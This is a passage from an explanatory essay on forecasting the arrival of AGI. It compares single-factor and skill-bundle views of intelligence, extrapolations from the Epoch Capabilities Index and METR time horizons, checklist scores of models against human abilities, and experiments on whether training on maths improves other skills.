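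Finally, the factor depends on the choice of benchmarks. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because its tasks included tests of next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of next-word prediction or vision, so their analysis could not have found a separate factor for either. None of these studies tested robots on physical tasks such as folding laundry, so a general factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance in benchmark scores does not show whether physical skill correlates with the other abilities.

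### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, each with a different explanation for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers do completely different work to improve each one because customers want models that can do everything.

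A factor that explains 75 percent of the variance in benchmark scores could reflect one ability or companies with large budgets spending on every ability. The small gap between Epoch AI's correlations within categories and across them is ambiguous for the same reason. Cases where a developer improved one ability and the others did not improve are more informative.

Claudiness may be such a case. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. That fits the contingent world better, but Epoch AI calls it "not very strong evidence", and the component is small enough that one general ability plus a little specialisation would also explain it.

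In the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse next-word prediction (−0.50). In a strictly deep world, one change should not push two abilities in opposite directions. However, the two smallest InstructGPT models had by far the lowest next-word scores, and Burnell and colleagues suspect that these models may have been too small for instruction tuning not to damage them.

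Krakauer claims to have found more general trade-offs. After he removed the first component from five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and he concludes that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the first component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight. Once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to nearly zero, so a model that is above zero on some must be below it on others. The ten correlations will then average about −1/4 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. Which pairs remained positive is still informative. Competition maths correlated with graduate-level science questions, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that some narrower abilities exist below the general factor.

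Epoch AI thinks developers' spending is better evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, and would have less reason to do so if one general ability were enough for every task. But training on this data may improve many other skills too.

Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, but they beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Whether AI models have a general factor may therefore depend on how they are trained. If so, evidence from the years when developers mainly added more text may not apply to the models they now train on particular jobs.

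Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that they cannot have practised, and checking whether the scores follow the general factor. The picture version of Raven's matrices was a small test of this kind, but it included too few models to settle the question. Even with a larger test, outsiders could not be sure what is unusual for a model, because they do not know what developers put into its training data.

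The same rising scores would support different forecasts in the two worlds. In the deep world, a rising general factor should also improve abilities that no benchmark covers, including those needed for jobs that developers have never thought about. In the contingent world, Epoch AI expects scores to keep rising across the board only while revenue and investment let developers pay for each improvement. Models would improve little at work that nobody has paid to train them for.

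## If intelligence is one quantity, how is a date for AGI worked out?

In Epoch AI's deep world, a single ability governs how well a model does at every task, so a forecaster can work out a date for AGI from one line on a graph. She chooses a scale for that ability, fits a trend to existing models, marks the level at which a machine would match people, and finds the year in which the trend reaches the mark. If the trend is a straight line,

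years left = (human mark − present value) ÷ yearly gain

People dispute the present value and the yearly gain, but they can estimate both from data about AI models. Estimating the human mark requires comparing AI with people. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. Erdil (2025) recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that Hanson assumed progress would continue at the same pace and got a date a century or more away.

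### Computing power and the brain

An older method measures intelligence by computing power and takes the brain's computing power as the human level. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second. He combined this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

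Training a mind takes far more computation than running it for a second. Erdil uses a lower figure for the brain, 10^15 operations per second, and a person has lived for about a billion (10^9) seconds by the age of 30, so

computation in a human upbringing = 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used about that total as the lowest of her "biological anchors". These were guesses at how much computation was needed to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, was an estimate of all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted each anchor, forecast how much computation developers could afford each year, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

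Her anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depends heavily on which one you believe. The largest training runs passed 10^24 operations in about 2023 without producing what most people would call AGI, so the lowest anchor was evidently too low for the methods of that year. We can't work out by how much from the brain's operation count. Erdil concludes that AI algorithms are still worse than the brain's in many domains, and he gives at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

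### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Forecasters who use a scale based on what models can do, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), don't have to guess how much computation an ability needs. In September 2026 Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. It estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year.

Suppose that a machine matches people at 175. Then

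(175 − 167) ÷ 15 = 0.53 years

and AGI arrives in about March 2027. If the mark is 210 instead, it is 43 points away, and the date becomes July 2029. Both marks are only illustrations, and nothing in the index favours one over the other. Epoch AI explains that the scale has no maximum and that a value means nothing except in comparison with other models' values.

One could try to find the human mark by giving people the same benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks, one of visual puzzles and one of advanced maths, both have a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2. A group of adults scores 88 percent on the puzzles, which puts them at 175, and 12 percent on the maths, which puts them at 155. The 20-point difference equals sixteen months of progress. If they solved every puzzle, the curve would give them no finite value.

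People and AI models have different strengths. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, suggests that each group has its own general factor and that the two factors correlate poorly. If so, people have no single place on the models' scale. A forecaster also has to decide which people to compare models with, since a threshold set at the median adult would be much lower than one set at the best specialist in each subject.

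### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon seems to solve this problem because its units are hours of human work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it after finding that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve:

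chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20 percent chance on tasks four times as long.

A model can reliably complete some tasks at its 50 percent horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

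The horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, it fails too rarely for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore draws on a wider range of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

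Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But a forecaster has to decide how long a task AGI should be able to complete. Lewis observes that METR and others seem to favour one month, while the AI Futures Project has extrapolated the 80 percent horizon to between about 3 and 125 years. The table applies these task lengths to Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours in spring 2026, assuming that the horizon doubles every four months and that a year has 2,000 working hours.

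| Scale | Assumed human mark | Distance left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 175 | 8 points | March 2027 |
| ECI | 210 | 43 points | July 2029 |
| 80% horizon | One working month | 5.4 doublings | Early 2028 |
| 80% horizon | 3 working years | 10.6 doublings | Late 2029 |
| 80% horizon | 125 working years | 15.9 doublings | Summer 2031 |

The longest task in the table is about 1,500 times as long as the shortest, but using the longest instead of the shortest as the mark delays the date by only three and a half years. The choice matters less when the trend doubles quickly. If it doubled every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, it would not reach 125 years until 2035.

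METR does not equate a model's time horizon with the ability to do a job. Its task timings are closer to those of a new employee or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. A long horizon also requires long, connected tasks, so solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems does not demonstrate a thousand-hour horizon.

### Why scale might raise the ability itself

All these dates assume that the trend will continue. The main reason for thinking so is that scale might raise the general ability itself. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured the scaling law that relates a language model's prediction error to the computation used in training:

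error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 11 percent. The relation held over a range of more than a millionfold.

Agüera y Arcas's argument about next-word prediction is one possible explanation of how lower error could produce general ability. Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, most of the avoidable error is on words that depend on something harder, such as the result of a calculation or the point of a legal argument.

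The early success of language models against specialised programs fits this account. Erdil also points to a 2016 list by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't mention programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation. Erdil attributes AI's later ability to do these tasks to scale and better algorithms.

This is good evidence that scale can produce abilities nobody aimed for, though it does not show that they are all one ability. Since about 2024, much of the progress in coding and maths has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers and works best where a computer can check them. We cannot infer from the law for next-word prediction how far gains from this training will extend.

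### Generality as a threshold

Some people hold a stronger version of the single-factor view, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The online essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any possible computation given enough time and memory. A set of rules that falls just short of Turing-completeness cannot do this, however fast the machine is. The essay proposes that the equivalent in a mind is the ability to form and use new abstractions of any kind. On this account, language models learn an enormous number of abstractions in training but cannot build new ones, and making the models larger will not change that.

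If this is right, a trend fitted to today's models cannot give a date for AGI, because none of those models has crossed the threshold. Test scores could rise for decades without any model crossing it, or somebody could find the missing mechanism next year. The essay also allows for a "weak" AGI, in which the general mechanism exists but has little computing power and rarely controls what the system does. Such a system would look much like an ordinary model from outside, so its test scores might not show that it had crossed the threshold.

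Even if generality is all-or-nothing, as the comparison with Turing-completeness suggests, the date when machines match people could still depend on quantities that rise gradually. Many very simple systems are Turing-complete, and their usefulness then depends on speed and memory. The essay itself points out that people had modern-sized brains for thousands of years before they built civilisations.

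There is also some evidence against the essay's claim that systems below the threshold are useless for intellectual progress. METR found in late 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, mostly by assisting people. Someone who believes in the threshold must either say that the models used there have already crossed it or accept that a system below it can contribute a good deal to research.

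### The spacing of the scale

Lewis argues that none of these scales measures how much better one model is than another. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose determines the distances between models. A cruder curve, a straight line cut off at the top and bottom, fits the data about as well and would space the models differently. In an early version of the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive.

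Time horizons lead to stranger results if we treat them as amounts of ability. Opus 4.6's horizon was 426 minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, which was 293 minutes, so one version update would count for more than all previous progress in AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

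Relabelling an axis does not change the date, since the mark for human level moves too. The date does depend on which version of the scale the forecaster extends in a straight line. If a horizon rises from 4 hours to 8 in four months, a straight line on a logarithmic scale has it doubling every four months and reaching a working month about eighteen months later. A straight line on a linear scale has it gaining 4 hours every four months, which takes more than thirteen years to reach the same point.

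METR replies that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and that it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. The ECI gives a similar rate. Epoch AI reported at the index's launch that about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months.

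Lewis doubts that this agreement is independent confirmation. Both scales seem to show progress speeding up in 2024, and he suggests this is because testers were then adding harder reasoning tasks that separate models more sharply. He calls his evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. METR's reply seems adequate for a forecast a year or two ahead, but it gives much less support to one that extends the line to tasks that would take 125 years, which nobody has timed.

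### The spending behind the trend

The trend could also slow if developers stop increasing their spending. By Kaplan's formula, each further 11 percent cut in error takes ten times as much computation as the last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and infers a median of three years to AGI. But it predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand that training so quickly.

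Better software offsets some of this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Progress could therefore continue even if training runs stopped growing, but it would probably be slower, because researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better software.

In the ECI example, suppose the rate halves to 7.5 points a year at the start of 2028. The date for a human mark of 175 doesn't change, because the trend has passed it by then. The date for a mark of 210 moves from July 2029 to early 2031.

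The rate could also rise. METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main figures. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed roughly 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. If the whole frontier moved at 30 ECI points a year, it would reach 210 in early 2028.

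Cotra, who now works at METR, has said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam is less convinced. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he notes that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

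### Abilities that no benchmark tests

An index can only include work that somebody has turned into a test. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research tasks. At 80 percent success, OpenAI's models managed tasks of about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for faulty tasks and tools, and Google's managed tasks of about 9 minutes. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

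Part of that gap comes from the unit of measurement, since METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider may be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap would also matter little on an exponential trend, because a factor of thirty-three is about five doublings, or twenty months at the recent pace. Naam's more serious point is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, real work has its own, slower trend, and no fixed correction to the benchmark trend will give the right date.

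METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although the horizons differ widely. This supports the idea that abilities rise together, at least on tasks that can be checked automatically. The November 2026 update is less encouraging for tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

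Where models still fail almost completely, there is no trend to extend. Erdil gives the examples of robotics and remote office work, neither of which had good benchmarks in early 2025. A straight line drawn from scores near zero might put success decades or centuries away. He thinks such an estimate would be far too late, because AI models have often acquired abilities suddenly.

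## If intelligence is a bundle of skills, how much is left to build?

Forecasters who see intelligence as a bundle of skills need to list the abilities that make up human intelligence, judge which of them machines already have, and estimate how long developers will take to build the rest, instead of extrapolating from a single trend. Those who use this method still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Robin Hanson's survey of AI experts pointed to a date a century or more away, while a forecast based on one published checklist gives an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

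### Minsky, Hanson and Drexler

Marvin Minsky gave the view its best-known statement in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a huge collection of small agents, each of which does something too simple to need intelligence. In one of his examples, a child builds a tower of blocks using an agent called Builder, which consists of simpler agents that begin the tower, add to it and stop. Adding a block takes further agents that find it, grasp it and put it in place. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from the great variety of such parts and the ways they work together, not from a single principle. If he was right, developers have no general ability to scale up.

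Hanson defended a related view in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where he and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it because he attributed most ability to content, meaning accumulated knowledge and specialised methods, and much less to architecture, the general design of a mind. As an economist, he pointed out that most growth comes from many small innovations in different places. He also praised Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had been typing common-sense facts into a computer since 1984. He learned from Lenat that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

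Yudkowsky replied by comparing people with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated only several million years ago, which left evolution little time to add many complex new abilities. Yet people farm, do chemistry and have travelled to the moon, and evolution selected them for none of these. He inferred that a few improvements in architecture can raise ability in many fields at once, and that an AI system able to improve its own architecture might therefore advance very quickly. Hanson answered that people pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned, so content built up over generations. Yudkowsky also denied that Cyc's stored sentences amounted to knowledge. He suggested replacing the English names in such a program with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do.

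Language models have since provided some evidence for each man's view. Nearly all the knowledge in these models comes from a huge body of human writing, as Hanson would expect. But a fairly simple learning method extracted it, whereas decades of typing facts into Cyc produced nothing comparable.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to the AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected developers to automate their own research step by step and to produce a growing range of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. He called the end point Comprehensive AI Services. On his account, capability comes from the development process, which would include services that create new services. Together, these services could do everything an AGI could, even if nobody built a single system with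 all those abilities. A forecaster looking only for such a system could therefore miss the point when AI matched people at every task.

### The ten-ability score

Unlike these three writers, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supplied a checklist, in *A Definition of AGI*. They count an AI system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They used the CHC model of human abilities to derive ten components, each worth 10 points out of 100, and scored two OpenAI models on them.

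| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
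| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what recent experience has taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things quickly without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks fast | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each component is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what others believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adaptation, which is tested by having the test-taker work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 did not earn the adaptation point. In memory retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency and none of the 4 for avoiding invented facts.

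Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. In these tests a model has to, for instance, recall the name of a person introduced the day before, or prepare a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week. A language model's parameters do not change after training, so it starts each session without what it learned in the last one.

In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of models had followed. Anyone can apply the tests to a newer model by hand, because the definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed dataset.

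Burnell and colleagues, who proposed the rival profile of ten faculties, think existing efforts, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says such tests have an independent basis in human psychology, but that somebody still has to choose how to adapt them to machines and how much weight to give each one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. Even if memory storage counted for 20 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80, GPT-5's total would fall only from 57 to 51.

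The choice of abilities on the list matters more. In September 2026 Gary Marcus, a co-author of the definition, disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The consultancy Forrester criticised Marcus in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* for moving from the definition he had helped to write to ten requirements he had named in a bet. Forrester thought several of these were closer to superintelligence. A forecaster who uses the harder list gets a later date from the same evidence.

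If the total score kept rising at the rate it did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months. But if we extend each row of the table separately, working memory would reach 10 only in late 2032, and memory storage, memory retrieval and speed never would. Those three did not improve between the two models, so the whole 30-point gain came from other abilities.

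### How the rule for combining skills changes the answer

Suppose that a model scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. Its mean score is 91, which sounds close to AGI. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is

(100⁹ × 10)^(1/10) = 79

and the minimum is 10. Now suppose that the weak ability improves by 10 points a year and that we declare AGI when the combined score reaches 95.

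| Rule | Score now | What the weak ability has to reach | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 91 | 50 | 4 years |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 60 | 5 years |
| Minimum | 10 | 95 | 8.5 years |

The longest wait is more than twice the shortest, even though the model and its rate of progress are the same in every row. If the weak ability does not improve, no rule gives a date.

Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. He recalculated GPT-5's result with a series of stricter averages, using a slightly earlier version of the scores that added up to 58. The geometric mean was 16, and the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, was 0. His preferred measure averages over the whole series and gives 24.

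The 16 means little because it depends on the number Fourati substituted for a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would have made its geometric mean zero, so he used a tiny positive number instead. Had he used 1 percent, the result would have been about 39. But his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on this choice. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30 percent of the human level and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54. People using the two averages would therefore disagree about whether the improvement was important.

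Hendrycks and colleagues report an average score, yet they compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. They warn that a system with 90 points but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

Whether the mean or the minimum is the right rule depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. Developers already rely on such substitutions, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A programmer who wants a model to know a large codebase can put all of it into the context window, the text the model can consider at one time, so that working memory substitutes for long-term memory. A search tool similarly makes up for poor recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds brittle and costly, and think they fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated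 experience. That failure need not matter to an employer who wants an afternoon's work done, so the mean may be a fair guide to short jobs, while the minimum is a better guide to long ones.

### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, combines skills in another way. It rates a system's performance relative to people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The framework separately classes a system as narrow or general.

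A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, so the model with nine perfect abilities and one very poor one could get a high rating. But Morris and colleagues treat metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, as prerequisites for generality. If the model's one poor ability is learning, it may not qualify as general.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI. They matched several well-known definitions of AGI, including Legg's, to Competent AGI, and OpenAI's economic definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

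Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the framework in 2025 for treating generality as all-or-nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This seems an improvement for anyone who thinks of intelligence as a bundle of skills, since a system can have more or fewer of them.

### Jaggedness

All these rules would give similar answers if abilities improved together, but in practice they have not. Researchers call a model's profile jagged when the model is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. GPT-5's scores of 10 for mathematics and 0 for memory storage are an example. Jaggedness also occurs on a much smaller scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that are highly competent on some requests and error-prone on closely related ones,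 and notes that slightly rewording a request can move a model from one to the other. It traces the idea to a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

Forecasters can learn little about the time left until AGI by counting the skills AI has already mastered. Sarma and colleagues write that a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent.

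Some people think the raw intelligence is already there and the missing fifth comes mostly from the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and available actions. Todd disagrees in *Do we already have AGI?* because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in basic skill. He adds that even if better software would close them, writing that software is a large part of the work, and AGI does not exist until someone writes it.

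### Does a long list mean a late date?

Hanson expects AGI to take a long time because he thinks intelligence consists of a vast number of separate skills. If he is right, and each field of AI has come only a small part of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, no single discovery will supply the rest. But someone can accept his view of intelligence and still expect AGI soon, if developers can afford to train every missing skill into their models directly.

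The time needed to train the missing skills depends heavily on how fast the industry grows. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models lack 20,000 skills and developers can train 2,000 a year. They would need ten years. If rising investment let them double that rate every year, they would need only about three and a half. The length of the list would then hardly matter, because developers would complete most of it in the last year. But this calculation assumes that developers know how to train every skill and need only the money. If nobody knows how to train even one of the skills, that can hold up AGI however much money is available.

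In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted AI's gaps in the ten abilities by whether closing them takes ordinary engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a change as large as the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They concluded that ordinary engineering would be enough for every gap except memory storage, which needs a breakthrough on the scale of the reasoning models. Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.

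Their case is fairly good for some of the abilities. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 44 percent in May 2024 to 71 percent in August 2025, compared with 89 percent for people. At the time, a small company called Sesame AI had much better voice models than the industry leaders, which suggests that the leaders had neglected audio rather than hit a barrier. Top models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they got the puzzles as text instead of pictures. This implies that the models' main problem was poor vision and that their reasoning was good enough, which a single overall score would not have shown.

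The argument is weaker for physical intuition. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected improvement anyway, because general progress in AI tends to improve many abilities at once. That reasoning relies on the single-factor view, so someone who believes skills are strictly separate could not use it.

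Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in these figures. The other nine abilities add up to 90 points at most, so a model must earn more than half the points for memory storage to pass 95. His forecast therefore depends on his judgement that the breakthrough in memory has at least an even chance of happening by 2028. A model could pass 95 with only slightly more than half the memory storage of a well-educated adult, so someone who judges a model by its weakest ability would not yet count it as AGI.

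### Skills that nobody has listed yet

Even a complete list of the skills people use today would leave out the ability to learn new ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on everything accountants do this year. Next year the tax rules and software change, and an accountant has to learn the new ones on the job. Much of what she knows is also specific to her office, such as which client always pays late and who can explain an odd entry from last March, and no developer had the chance to include this in training.

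The three frameworks treat this ability differently. In Hendrycks and colleagues' score, memory storage and adaptation together make up 11 of 100 points, so a system that retained nothing and adapted to nothing could still get 89. Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties but do not average them, so a weakness in learning stays visible. Morris and colleagues require a system to be able to learn before they count it as general.

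Drexler's scheme suggests a reply to the objection. If creating a new skill is itself a service, the industry can learn even though each model stays fixed, and the list grows as the work changes. Whether this is good enough depends on how fast and how expensive the service is. If it could produce a new skill overnight from a handful of examples, the accountant's employer would hardly notice that the model wasn't learning by itself. If it needs several months and thousands of graded examples, a developer can justify the expense for new tax rules, which affect every accountant in the country, but not for the habits of one office.

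## Does training a model on one skill improve its other skills?

If training on one skill improves the rest, developers do not have to train every missing skill separately and could close a long list of gaps quickly. Correlations between benchmarks cannot show whether this happens, because they look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. Researchers can get better evidence by training a model on maths alone and comparing its scores in other subjects before and after. Both sets of scores come from the same model, so differences in size, release date or budget cannot explain a change. On a strict single-factor view, scores should rise in every subject, while on a strict skill-bundle view they should rise only in maths and perhaps the subjects closest to it.

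### From maths to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran this experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. They trained three copies, all on maths problems. One was trained by reinforcement learning, using only the final answers. The other two were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, here written by a larger model. The table gives percentage scores, and its last column shows the supervised copy that was better at maths.

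| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
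| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Spotting invented statements | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning improved all eight of the other scores, while supervised fine-tuning lowered six. So the same maths problems can help or harm a model's other skills depending on the training method. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing models, which they attribute to how much each method changes the model's existing behaviour. Reinforcement learning changed the model's next-word probabilities far less than supervised fine-tuning did.

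The size of the benefit is less certain. Huan and colleagues found that the average relative gain on the four other reasoning tests was about 80 percent of the average relative gain on maths. Without the planning test, the figure is about 15 percent. Planning scores rose from 11 to over 65 under both methods, so the original model may simply have failed to give its answers in the required form.

### Some skills benefit from almost any training

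Results from training only on maths may not hold for other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, therefore trained separate copies of two older Qwen models on each of six fields, using 3,000 problems per field. The models improved at maths, programming and science when trained on other fields. They improved little at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output unless they were trained on those tasks directly.

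*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a smaller model trained on 5,000 problems from one of four fields. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on each test.

| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
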